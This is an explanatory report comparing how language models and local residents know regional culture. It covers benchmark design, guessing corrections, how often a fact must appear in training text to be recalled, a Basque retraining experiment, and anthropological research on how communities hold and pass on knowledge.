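# Regional cultural knowledge in large language models and in the people who live there

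## What regional cultural knowledge is and how models are tested on it

Regional cultural knowledge is knowledge of the food, customs, speech and history of one part of a country rather than the whole country. For example, in *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five parts of India what gift is usually given to new parents. The answer was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and the West, and jewellery with sweets in Central India.

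For items about the South, a resident is someone who has lived there for years, in Chennai for example, and can answer from experience, such as visiting cousins with a new baby or shopping with an aunt who knew what to buy. Someone from Delhi is an outsider for these items and has to rely on a film, a colleague's story, or the guess that Chennai does what Delhi does. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. It has no experience of living anywhere and relies on its training text, the enormous body of writing its developers fit it to before anyone uses it. If enough people have written about bangles for new parents in the South, the model may well produce that answer. If most of what they wrote concerns baby gifts in general, it will probably produce an answer that would fit any city in India.

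A region here is a part of a country with its own practices. Its size varies widely between studies. Each of the five Indian regions covers several states and many millions of people, while researchers in the United States have worked with single counties. Chennai and Bangalore are both in the South, but a resident of either city might disagree with a single answer given for both.

### Benchmarks, items and scores

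Researchers test this knowledge with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with accepted answers. An item is one question with its accepted answer and any wrong options. NAAIMES (2026), a network that publishes guidance for evaluators, defines a multiple-choice item as one in which the model selects from several potential answers. In a short-answer item, the model produces the answer itself. The gift question can be asked in either format, with a blank to fill or with jewellery, bangles, clothes and sweets as options.

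Multiple-choice items are easy to mark, but they test recognition, and what they measure depends heavily on the wrong options. For *IndoCulture* (Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024), local people in eleven Indonesian provinces wrote the items, with wrong options that could be right in another province. The editors removed items with obvious answers. For instance, if a breakfast item offers one traditional dish and two foods common all over Indonesia, a visitor could choose correctly without local knowledge.

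Short-answer questions have no options that could hint at the answer, but someone must decide which answers count as correct. *BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday life in 16 countries and regions, accepts a model's answer if local respondents gave it to the same question. Reviewers first group variants such as "sleep" and "go to bed". The rule is fairly generous, since an answer from one respondent in five is enough.

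Accuracy is the share of items a test taker gets right or, where markers give partial credit, the average score per item. According to NIST, the US standards agency, evaluators often compute it as a plain mean of question scores without making clear whether they want to measure performance on this fixed set of questions or on all the similar questions that could have been in the set. For regional knowledge, people nearly always care about the second, but the sets can be small. *CARTE*, a French benchmark (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026), has 107 items on Corsica. These cover only part of what there is to know about the island, and each one can change the Corsican score by almost a percentage point.

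Multiple-choice scores also contain luck. The chance level is the accuracy that blind guessing would give: a third with three options, as in the Indonesian items, and a quarter with four. If a test taker knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly among k options on the rest, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = p + (1 − p) / k

An accuracy of 60% then corresponds to knowing 40% of the answers on a three-option test, but 50% on a five-option test. People and models can often rule out some options, so the formula tends to overstate what they know. On the French benchmark, the fifth option is always "I don't know", which counts as wrong. A test taker who knows nothing would score 20% by picking at random among all five options, 25% by guessing among the four real answers, and zero by always choosing "I don't know".

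Whether a score of 60% is good depends on the human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that baselines must be more rigorous and transparent before people and models can be meaningfully compared. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, a report should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. For regional items, the most important qualification is where a person has lived, and researchers require different lengths of residence. Mahendra and colleagues wanted at least ten years in the province, while Myung and colleagues wanted more than half a lifetime in the country, though they had to relax this for North Korea.

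However, neither group is a human baseline in itself, because their job was to write the items or supply the accepted answers. The difference matters most for what people do not know. When a respondent for Myung and colleagues chose "I don't know", the researchers set the response aside and collected another, until they had five valid answers or more than five people had said they didn't know. This is a sensible way to build an answer key, but the key comes only from people who had an answer, so a reader who treats it as what a typical resident knows will overestimate that knowledge.

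### Four kinds of item

A test item can mention a place without testing knowledge of it. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) drew up the division below for whole countries, but the division also works for regions within a country.

- The answer is the same everywhere. If twelve mangoes cost 240 rupees, one costs 20, in Kerala as in Punjab. A model that gets this wrong in Malayalam but right in English probably has trouble with Malayalam, or with sums in Malayalam, and its knowledge of Kerala doesn't come into it.

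- The answer depends on the region. The gift for new parents belongs here. If the question names no region, the test taker has to supply one, knowingly or not. The region whose practices a model gives as the national answer in such cases is its default region.

- The item concerns a widely documented regional fact, one that major reference works record, usually in English too. An example from the French benchmark is the forest in Ille-et-Vilaine, in Brittany, that tradition links with King Arthur and Merlin's tomb. The answer is Brocéliande, and plenty of people who have never set foot in Brittany know it.

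- The item concerns locally held knowledge, which people have recorded mainly in the community's own language or in specialist sources, or have hardly written down at all. One of the Indonesian items is about a pregnant woman of the Korowai, a people of Papua. The test taker must decide whether she goes to her parents, stays with her husband in a stilt house, or withdraws to the forest until the birth.

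These kinds overlap. What a pregnant woman does before the birth also depends on the region, so the Korowai item could go under the second heading as well as the fourth. What counts as regional also depends on scale. The side of the road people drive on varies between countries but not within India, so a question about it would be no use in a benchmark of Indian regions.

The wording of an item can also let a test taker answer it without the knowledge it seems to test. In one French item, the test taker must name the territory, annexed in 1768, whose notaries went on using Italian until the middle of the nineteenth century. The answer is Corsica, and anyone who remembers when France acquired it can answer from the date alone, without the specialist knowledge of notaries that the item seems to require.

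Whether cultural knowledge counts as widely documented or locally held depends on how it is recorded, not on how common or important the practice is. Millions of people may do something every morning and never write it down, and a locally held custom can become widely documented in an afternoon if someone writes a good encyclopedia article about it.

### Facts, practices and values

A reference book can settle a question about a place such as Brocéliande, but formal sources rarely record everyday practices. Myung and colleagues give the examples of what one typically finds in the backyard of a house and what preschool children have as a snack. No authority can rule on such questions, so the accepted answer is whatever enough residents say it is, and a person who lives a little differently from the neighbours can be wrong about life in their own town. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues preferred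 verifiable facts to subjective judgments about culture, which makes their items easier to defend but further from daily life.

Living in a place does not teach people every fact about it. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), a benchmark of US counties, divides local knowledge into a physical side (direct contact with the place), a cognitive side (its culture and history) and a relational side (ties between people). Its items draw on statistics that include the share of residents who have been in the same home for more than five years and the total number of ballots cast in 2020. A lifelong resident will know which families never moved and who turns up at the polling station. Hardly anyone will know the two figures, but a model's training data might have included both in a census table.

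This report covers knowledge of cultural norms but not values, though some test items come close to the boundary. One Indonesian item, set in North Sumatra, is about whether two colleagues may marry if their mothers have the same clan name. A resident who knows what custom there allows can answer correctly even if they think the custom is absurd. Measuring whether residents or models endorse the norm would require a different kind of test.

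### Central and peripheral regions

A central region is near a country's political, economic or media centre, and a peripheral one is far from it. But "near" can mean several things, and a region can be near in one sense and far in another.

In Spain, the Basque Country is more peripheral than Castilla-La Mancha by distance from the capital but more central by income. It is a long way from Madrid and is one of the country's richest regions per head, while Castilla-La Mancha borders Madrid and is among the poorer ones. Their populations are about the same size, so a ranking by population would hardly separate them.

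Ranking regions by how much has been written about them gives yet another order. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues' item counts give a rough idea of this for France, since they worked from open-access documents and attribute the uneven coverage to the availability of sources. Centre-Val de Loire, next to the Paris region, has 137 items, while Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, far away on the Mediterranean, has 331. Bourgogne-Franche-Comté has 329, slightly more than the 324 for the Paris region, which has several times as many inhabitants. These counts are weak evidence because they also depend on which documents the researchers picked and which items survived their checks. Still, a region can evidently be small and well documented, or close to the capital and thinly documented. The amount of written material is probably the most directly relevant measure for a system that learns from text. It is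 also the hardest to obtain, because nobody has a full count and much of the local material is hard to find. Gao and colleagues point to county newsletters, forum threads and municipal reports, which search engines index patchily and which come in many formats.

For the American benchmark, Gao and colleagues classify counties as urban, suburban or rural using an official scale from 1 to 9, without reference to the national capital. Los Angeles County, on the opposite coast from Washington, has the most urban rating, while a farming county a few hours' drive from Washington can be rural. A finding about "peripheral" regions in one country may therefore have little to do with a similar finding in another, so each needs to be reported with the criterion used to define "peripheral".

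### Evenness, level and the questions to answer

A regional gap is the difference in accuracy between items about one region and items about another. Evenness is how little accuracy varies across regions, regardless of how high it is. Suppose one model gets 35% on every province of a country, and another gets 90% on the capital's province and 70% on the remotest. The first model is perfectly even, while the second has a gap of 20 points but answers twice as many items correctly about the remotest province. If the items have three options, guessing would give about 33% in every province, so the even model may know almost nothing about any of them.

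Whether text gives models a better-balanced picture of a country than its people have depends on three questions. One is whether a model covers the regions more evenly than people do, and the answer can change a lot with which people one means. A single resident of Aceh, tested on all eleven of the Indonesian provinces, would presumably do well on Aceh and much worse on Papua. If residents of each province answer only the items about their own, their combined scores could be high everywhere. A model could easily have more even knowledge than any one person and still know less about each province than its residents do.

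The next question is how large the regional gaps in models are, between which regions, and by which meaning of central and peripheral.

The last question is whether those gaps are real. A score difference can be a dataset artefact, meaning it comes from how people chose, wrote or marked the items rather than from what the test taker knows. Mahendra and colleagues had two writers for each province. If the pair in Aceh wrote more convincing wrong options than the pair in Bali, a model that knew both provinces equally well would score lower on Aceh.

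## How local life gets into training text and from there into a model's answers

The Axuri Beltza is a dance from Jaurrieta, a small town in Navarre. In *BERTAQA*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024) asked language models where it comes from, with two towns in other Basque provinces as the wrong options. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the best models in the study, got it wrong. The researchers could find the answer on the web, though not easily.

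For a model to answer a question about the Axuri Beltza correctly, people have to dance it, someone has to write about it, and the text has to go online. A crawler, a program that copies web pages, has to collect the text, and the developers' filters have to keep it. The model then has to learn the fact in training and produce it when someone asks. Information about a region can be lost at any of these steps, and later steps rarely make up for the loss because, for example, a crawler can only collect pages that someone has written.

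### From the town square to a web page

The first losses occur because some local life is never written down, and local news in the United States gives a fair idea of where these losses are largest. According to Talking Points Memo's *Wealthier, Urban Americans Have Access To More Local News*, counties with ten or more news outlets are overwhelmingly urban or densely suburban, while "news deserts", which have hardly any local news, are usually rural. Counties with an average household income above $80,000 can support ten or more outlets, while those at $54,000 or less are more likely to be deserts, as are some poor parts of big cities. Rural people who do have local media told Pew Research Center that these media mostly cover another area, such as a nearby city.

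City life goes unrecorded too. For *Collective Narrative Grounding*, Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026) held three workshops in Atlanta, where 24 residents told stories around a large map of their neighbourhood. One had walked home for almost an hour in muddy boots after a festival in the park, because there were no proper sidewalks. The researchers then asked GPT-5 20 factual questions drawn from the workshops. It answered 4 correctly, 12 partially or vaguely, and 3 incorrectly (the paper doesn't account for the last one). In most of the failures, the missing fact was in the residents' stories. Twenty questions is a very small test, but the model lacked much of what residents could say even about a large, well-documented city. Participants in *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025) similarly found that model answers about a place often felt "researched" and lacked the personal anecdotes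 that local people tell.

More local information is lost in the move online. Kennedy reports in *Digital startups are a bright spot* that fewer than 10% of digital-only news organisations in the US are in rural counties, where internet connections also tend to be worse. Roughly one American in seven lives outside a metropolitan area, so the shortfall per head is smaller than that figure suggests. Thebault-Spieker (2024) argued in *JTS Wisconsin Rural Economic Summit Talk* that the social web is "bypassing" rural communities much as highways once did, and that AI tools will lack rural information as a result.

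Volunteers could fill the gap, since anyone may write a Wikipedia article about a small town, but they write more about some places than others. *Collective Narrative Grounding* cites several earlier studies that found rural places under-represented in volunteer-made resources, a category that includes Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. Coverage also depends on language. Etxaniz and colleagues point out that the English Wikipedia is far bigger than the Basque one, but articles about Basque traditions, literature and music tend to be longer in Basque. Someone looking up the Axuri Beltza may therefore find more in the Basque Wikipedia.

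### From web page to training text

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science (2026)* reports that it holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion every month. The crawler does not log in anywhere, so it misses much of social media. If a town plans its festival in a members-only group, the archive will not include that discussion, however many people take part. The loss is probably greatest where such groups have replaced a local paper.

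The best figures on where web data comes from geographically cover image captions and compare whole countries. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) extracted locations from English captions for 20 everyday things, such as houses and flags, in three large collections. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the samples, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82). *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined four caption collections and found that the United States had the largest share in each, between 13.55% and 21.18% of the captions whose country could be identified. Its share was 14.59% in the collection from the English Wikipedia, so the encyclopedia was not much more balanced than the open web. Neither study breaks countries down into regions. India is among the most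 frequent countries in the second study, but captions about Mumbai and captions about a village in Nagaland are counted together.

Models show traces of the same skew. *Evaluation of Geographical Distortions in Language Models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) examined ten models and found Western countries over-represented and several African, Eastern European and Middle Eastern regions under-represented. One of its indicators uses the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model works with. A name that was common in the text used to build the tokenizer, such as "Paris", is likely to be a single piece, while a rare name such as "Jaurrieta" is likely to be split into several.

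Developers then filter the collected text, removing duplicates and pages that seem low in quality. FineWeb, a widely used filtered collection, holds over 15 trillion tokens of English (a token is a word or part of one), according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries (2026)*. Its companion collection for other languages has over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Even allowing for tokens being shorter than words, there is far more text in English than in all the other languages combined. Encyclopedias are tiny by comparison. The copy of Wikipedia examined in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default? (2026)* has about 4.3 billion tokens.

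It is much less clear how filters treat different regions of one country. Minimum size requirements are an obvious risk for small languages. For its collection of state media, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* kept only languages with more than 100,000 pages, which left 114. That threshold was reasonable for the paper's purpose, but a developer who set a similar one would lose whatever people have written only in the smaller languages. Filters may also remove text in local dialect because they classify it as bad writing, though these figures don't measure how often that happens.

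### How often a fact has to appear

In training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each stretch of text a little more likely. A fact that appears in thousands of documents shifts the parameters in the same direction many times, while a fact that appears twice causes only two small shifts, which later text may undo. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, add that for a rare fact the model can often predict text better on average by giving a common answer instead of the true one. By this logic, a model trained on little text about the Axuri Beltza and plenty about the dances of Biscay would tend to wrongly place the dance in Biscay. Their review also describes how later training can make a model hedge on obscure questions, and how the usual methods of choosing the next word discard unlikely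 words, which may include the correct rare name.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made the first large-scale measurement of how a model's recall of a fact varies with the number of related training documents. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. On average, accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, so doubling them would add about 3 points. The count is rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a sample contained anything relevant to the question.

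Kandpal and colleagues could largely rule out that questions about rare facts are simply harder, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those questions. They also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full web collection and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents lowered accuracy on those questions, most of all where many documents had been removed. It made little difference for rare facts, because the model trained on the full collection also answered few of those questions correctly.

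They were also sceptical that more web text would help. Document counts for the same questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five independently built training collections. Facts that are rare in one collection are rare in the others, so a region missing from one crawl will probably be missing from the next.

Those were models of 2022. Work since then has confirmed the link and made it more precise. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining (2025)* followed the open model OLMo through its training and found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicted recall across languages, from early on and increasingly as training continued. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For 16 of these models,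 with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the curve

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Quality runs from 0 to 1, P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The curve explains about 60% of the variation.

The most common topic in the study was climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and the rarest was the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve gives a quality of about 0.26 on the first and 0.04 on the second. For one with 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. The larger model is better on both topics, but the gap between its scores is twice as wide. Further growth narrows the gap only when a model nears the ceiling on common topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study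 at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 and 0.43. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic.

These numbers may not apply directly to food or festivals. The references were all in English, the number of works is only a proxy for the number of training documents, and nobody varied a topic's frequency while holding everything else fixed. Still, the general pattern agrees with *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which tested 201 models on 1,311 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models of known size, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Release date made no detectable difference, so a new small model may reason better than an old large one without knowing more obscure facts.

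Li's example, Hackergame, is close to local culture. It is an annual contest at a Chinese university whose challenges have idiosyncratic titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but gave made-up titles. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from several years. The organisers had put the official solutions online, where crawlers could presumably collect them. Models may well answer more accurately about a local tradition with a few hundred participants and a good website than about one with many thousands of participants and no website.

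### What Basque text changed

Research linking training documents to recall mostly concerns trivia and academic references, while BertaQA tests knowledge of a region. About half of its 4,756 three-option multiple-choice questions concern the Basque Country and its culture, and the rest concern the wider world. One Basque question is where the pelota champion Julian Retegi was born, and one global question is who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Etxaniz and colleagues took both sets from the same Basque source, with similar numbers of questions in each of eight subject areas, and had them professionally translated into English. Every question therefore exists in both languages, but the Basque questions are not individually matched to global questions of exactly the same difficulty.

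On the English version, GPT-4 Turbo answered 72.2% of the Basque items and 91.7% of the global ones correctly. Claude 3 Opus scored almost the same, and the gap averaged 26.7 points across all the models. Each item has three options, so lucky guesses make the gap look smaller than it is. Correcting for them with the guessing formula lowers GPT-4 Turbo's scores to about 58% and 88%, and those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 41.5% and 64.3% to about 12% and 47%.

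The gap between scores on global and Basque items changed with model size much as the S-shaped curve suggests. In the Llama 2 family, which was weak on Basque items throughout, it grew from 22.8 points in the smallest model to 28.5 in the largest. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, it shrank from 27.3 to 19.5 because the global items left little room for improvement. These models all date from early 2024 or earlier, and current ones very likely do better on the Basque items. Their gap may also be smaller, but the 2024 scores can't show whether it is.

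The most informative part of the study is a before-and-after comparison. An earlier project had continued the training of Llama 2 on Basque text, mostly from the web, with news as the largest part. Nobody had selected this text to match the quiz. Etxaniz and colleagues gave the English version of the test to the original models and to the retrained ones:

| Llama 2 model | Basque items, before and after | Global items, before and after | Gap, before and after |
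|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5% → 47.7% | 64.3% → 53.3% | 22.8 → 5.5 |
| 13 billion | 43.6% → 56.6% | 70.4% → 67.5% | 26.8 → 10.9 |
| 70 billion | 49.2% → 62.6% | 77.7% → 73.6% | 28.5 → 11.0 |

The largest model gained 13.5 points on English questions about Basque culture, although the new training text was in Basque. Global scores fell, when they should have risen if extra training simply made models better at quizzes. So it is quite likely that the content of the Basque text produced the gain, and that the original models were bad at Basque culture partly because their training text contained too little about it.

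In the smallest model, the gap between global and Basque scores shrank by 17.3 points, but 11.1 of these came from the model getting worse at global questions and only 6.2 from getting better at Basque ones. A reader who judged by the gap column alone would rate this model the best of the three.

The experiment has other limits. It had no comparison model trained on the same amount of extra text in another language, such as Catalan, or of English text about the Basque Country, so it can't separate the effect of the language from that of the subject matter. The researchers also did not count how many of the new documents mention each answer. Even the best retrained model scored almost 10 points below GPT-4 Turbo on the Basque items in English, so a large general model can answer questions about a region more accurately than a smaller one with special training.

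Results were similar on the Basque version of the test. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus lost only 2.7 and 0.6 points on the local items when they answered in Basque, while the original Llama 2 models fell close to chance. But the retrained Llama 2 models did slightly better in Basque than in English, and the largest scored 64.9% in Basque. They could use almost all of what they had learned from Basque text when answering in English.

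Etxaniz and colleagues also searched the web for the answers to 50 local items that the two best models had missed. They found some answers easily, found others only after several searches or a search in Basque, and found no correct answer for the rest. Their counts for the three groups add up to 60, so the exact shares are uncertain. One of the 50 items was about the number of echidna species, which has nothing to do with the Basque Country, but a few stray items like this hardly affect a gap of 20 points. The items without a findable answer matter more, because if people can't find a fact on the web, a model probably had little chance to learn it there.

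### American counties

The Basque Country has its own government, public television and a press in its own language. Most places have much less. Two studies show how models perform at the scale of US counties. For LocalBench, Gao and colleagues assembled 14,782 items on 526 counties: 6,120 from official statistics, 4,662 from local news from 2020 and 2021, and 4,000 from local Reddit forums from January 2024 to March 2025. An OpenAI model wrote the questions for the news and forum items, and a filter checked them.

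The scores were low. On items with non-numerical answers, such as which fungus raised a health concern in Honolulu, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52.5%, GPT-4.1 47.0% and GPT-4o 32.8%. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because some of the forum threads are newer than the model. On numerical items, where an answer had to be within 2% of the official figure, no model without web search got more than 12.8%. Size helped surprisingly little, as four Qwen models with between 14 and 235 billion parameters all scored about 28%. This seems to contradict the findings on size and recall. One possible explanation is that many of these facts appeared in a single news story or thread that may not have been in the training text, and a larger model can't recall a fact that was missing from its training text.

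Web search should help with this problem, but its results on LocalBench were mixed. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on rare facts rises sharply when it is given the right paragraph, and *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need (2026)* found the same when a system retrieved relevant documents from the model's own training text. On LocalBench's non-numerical items, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 52.5% to 56.8% and lowered GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 35.6%. With search, GPT-4.1 also declined to answer about 7% of these items, which can explain only part of its drop. On numerical items, search raised GPT-4.1 from 6.2% to 15.5% and did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The study's headline gain of 13.6 points for Gemini is misleading because it compares the larger Pro model with search to the smaller Flash model without it. These were 2025 products, and search tools have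 improved since, but they can only return pages that someone has put online.

In a separate audit of 1,000 wrong answers on LocalBench, *Collective Narrative Grounding* attributed 31.8% to missing facts, 23.4% to cultural misunderstanding, 12.4% to confusion between places, and 9.1% to outdated or mistimed information.

The benchmark has 6,823 urban, 4,166 suburban and 3,793 rural items, but Gao and colleagues do not report accuracy for each type of county. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) compares types of place using over 12,000 items from the same three kinds of source. On questions from local news, models did much better on urban areas, and their answers about rural areas were shallower. On questions from social media, they did worse on densely populated places. Models handled concrete questions about physical surroundings better than questions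 about a community's culture or the ties between its people.

The rural disadvantage in news fits what is known about where news outlets are located. The urban disadvantage in social media is harder to explain by a lack of text, since cities have plenty. Gao and Thebault-Spieker attribute it to slang and the complexity of urban conversations. Differences in the questions could also explain it, since a thread in a big city's forum may be about one bar among thousands, while a thread in a rural county may be about its only hospital. Residents' scores on the same items would help decide between these explanations. Even within one country and one study, models do not always know cities better than rural areas.

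### Does text even out the coverage?

There is a good case that a language model knows something about more regions of a country than most of the people who live there. Most people live in only a few regions, and someone who dances the Axuri Beltza every summer may never have been to Extremadura, while training text contains at least something about nearly every region. A model can also recall facts about a region nearly as well as facts about the capital from less text, because recall grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. For BLOOM, a thousandfold difference in documents corresponded to about 30 points of accuracy, so a model could answer questions about a remote valley with one diligent local historian almost as accurately as questions about a city.

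DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest models, did well on most of the 24 topics that Smith and colleagues tested, so its scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with how common each topic was. If the same is true of customs, the differences between reasonably well-documented regions should largely disappear as models grow. Where a region is still behind, the Basque experiment suggests that more text from that region can help.

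However, the same model scored only 0.43 on the rarest topic, and a topic with 32 scholarly works is still well documented compared with most of what the Atlanta residents talked about. The logarithm shrinks the difference between ten documents and ten thousand, but it doesn't help with a custom that has no documents at all. Undocumented customs are likely to be most common in places with the fewest outlets and the least material online, and different crawls tend to miss the same facts. Even for the Basque Country, which is rich and has its own media, the best models of 2024 scored about 20 points lower.

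Training text probably evens out coverage of widely documented regional facts, and larger models should even it out further. The argument is much weaker for locally held knowledge, because it assumes that someone has written the knowledge down where a crawler can find it. A resident of Jaurrieta can learn where the dance comes from by going to the square, even if nobody has written it down.

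## How people learn their own culture and how much of it each person knows

Maasai girls in southern Kenya learn about plants while they collect firewood. For *Ethnobotanical knowledge acquisition during daily chores*, Tian (2017) joined 12 girls aged 6 to 15 on day trips and recorded what they did. Children in a village in north-east Thailand learn about wild foods in much the same way, by watching, joining in and practising, according to *Children's traditional ecological knowledge of wild food resources*. Much of the research on how people acquire local knowledge concerns plants in farming and herding communities. Plants are convenient to study because it is much easier to count how many a person can name than to count what someone from Lyon knows about the city.

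Watching works well when a child can see what an action is for. In *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026) followed about 60 children in southern Ethiopia for two hours each and recorded 341 occasions on which a child learned something from someone else, nearly three an hour. Half the children were Nyangatom, who are herders, and half were Koygu, who think of themselves as hunters. The researchers defined teaching broadly, counting even teasing or setting a child a task. Teaching was associated with "opaque" knowledge, where the link between an action and its purpose isn't visible, but not with skills that have many steps. For example, the Nyangatom sit according to their generation, and although a child can see where the old men sit, someone probably has to explain the reason.

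Nyangatom and Koygu children live in the same district, but Nyangatom children learned more from parents and other adults, while Koygu children learned more from other children. For *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures*, Xu, Wood and colleagues (2026) asked 303 parents in the Republic of the Congo, Scotland and Seattle how children should learn. In all four communities, parents tended to say that children should learn from adults by imitation and teaching, and from other children by doing things together. These are parents' opinions and may differ from what their children do.

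Children also learn by hearing people talk, though the amount of talk varies. Tsimane toddlers in lowland Bolivia get less than a minute of it per daylight hour, according to the review *The cultural evolution of teaching*.

### Why so much of it stays unwritten

A grandmother who shows a child which leaves to pick has little reason to write the lesson down, since her neighbours already know it. The people who know most may also be the least able to write. In resettled villages in Ningxia, in north-west China, people with no schooling could name the most forage plants, and the number fell as schooling rose. *Changes in traditional ecological knowledge of forage plants in immigrant villages* suggests that people who cannot read learn by listening and memorising. Age may explain part of this pattern, because older villagers also named more plants and had probably spent less time at school.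 The link between more schooling and less local knowledge is weak where schools teach with the local culture in mind, according to the literature reviewed in *Distribution and Transmission of Medicinal Plant Knowledge in the Andean Highlands*.

Unrecorded knowledge can be lost when the person who holds it dies. *Ethnobotanical Study of Plants Used for Human Ailments*, on two districts in Ethiopia's Amhara region, cites earlier work that attributes the loss of knowledge among illiterate healers to the lack of formal written records.

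### How a community divides its knowledge

No resident knows everything that their community knows. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) cites a calculation by the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade that a person would have to learn more than one piece of information every waking minute to learn ten million by the age of twenty. People therefore have to divide knowledge among themselves, and they often do so in the same way that they divide work.

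In one Aguaruna community, women could identify more kinds of manioc than men. *Local plant knowledge and its variation among farmer's families* summarises research which found that in Boumba, Niger, old people knew most about medicinal plants, women about food plants and middle-aged men about fodder. Men in Ningxia used to know more than women about forage because they did more of the work of raising livestock, but they are losing this knowledge as they move into other jobs. A human baseline made up only of men, or only of students, could therefore badly underestimate what a region's residents know about some subjects.

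Older people usually know more than younger people, but the difference can be small. *Traditional knowledge and its transmission of wild edibles used by the Naxi* found that in a Naxi village in Yunnan, the number of wild foods people named rose only weakly with age (a coefficient of 0.19). In the hills of north-west Pakistan, people aged 41 to 45 knew more wild food plants than any other age group. Where parents pass most knowledge to their own children, each family tends to have its own specialities, according to work cited in *Gender differences in traditional knowledge of useful plants in a Brazilian community*.

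The Pakistani survey, *Folk knowledge of wild food plants among the tribal communities of Thakht-e-Sulaiman*, gives a rough idea of how much one person knows. Its figures imply a total of about 51 species across five villages, while the average person interviewed mentioned 17.5, or about a third. People probably know a somewhat larger share, since they forget to mention plants they would recognise. Even so, the people of a region can together score far higher than a typical resident.

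### Knowledge of other places

Plant knowledge also differed among the five villages. The researchers recorded 47 species in one, 40 and 36 in the next two, and 24 in each of the other two. Only 16 species were known in all five villages, and 9 were known in just one. Families had stronger contacts within their own village than with other villages, so a plant could be familiar in one village and unknown in another in the same hills.

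Similarly, Aguaruna women who belonged to the same kin and residential groups gave more similar answers about manioc than unrelated women did. Neither study measured how much knowledge declines with distance from home. But if people learn mainly by taking part in what happens nearby, their knowledge of a country should drop quickly beyond the places they visit. The survey also suggests that travel can matter more than distance. People in the two villages with the longest lists move seasonally between the foothills and the mountains, so they encounter the plants of both.

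People who leave for good, by contrast, can end up knowing less of their culture. Villagers said that the move of young Naxi to cities for work or education had severely disrupted the transfer of knowledge. In Ningxia, where whole communities had moved, young people knew less about the plants of the old homeland. Someone who was born in Aceh and left at the age of six may know less about it than someone who arrived twenty years ago.

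### Measuring knowledge without an answer key

An anthropologist who arrives in a village doesn't know the right answers to questions about its culture, so can't mark the villagers' replies. Romney and colleagues developed cultural consensus theory, which estimates both the right answers and each person's knowledge from how often people agree. It assumes that people who know a subject will give the same answers, while people who are guessing will agree only by chance. For example, two tennis players should agree about the rules of tennis more often than two people who have never played.

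The method makes three assumptions:

- Everyone is answering from the same answer key, so each question has one correct answer for the whole group.
- People answer independently. If they agree, it is because they know the answer or happen to guess alike, and not because they copied.
- The questions are about equally hard, so that one number can describe a person's knowledge of all of them. The researchers call this number competence.

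Suppose two people have competences d1 and d2, so that each knows that share of the answers, and every question has L options. They both know the answer with probability d1 × d2, and then they certainly agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a blind guess matches the other person's answer one time in L. Their expected rate of agreement, M, is therefore

M = d1 × d2 + (1 − d1 × d2) / L

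This has the same form as the guessing formula for test scores, with the other person's answers in place of the key. Rearranging it gives

d1 × d2 = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1)

If two people agree on 73% of four-option questions, then L = 4, M = 0.73 and d1 × d2 = (2.92 − 1) / 3 = 0.64. If they are equally competent, each knows 80% of the answers. But one could also know all the answers and the other 64%, and we can't tell from a single pair which is true.

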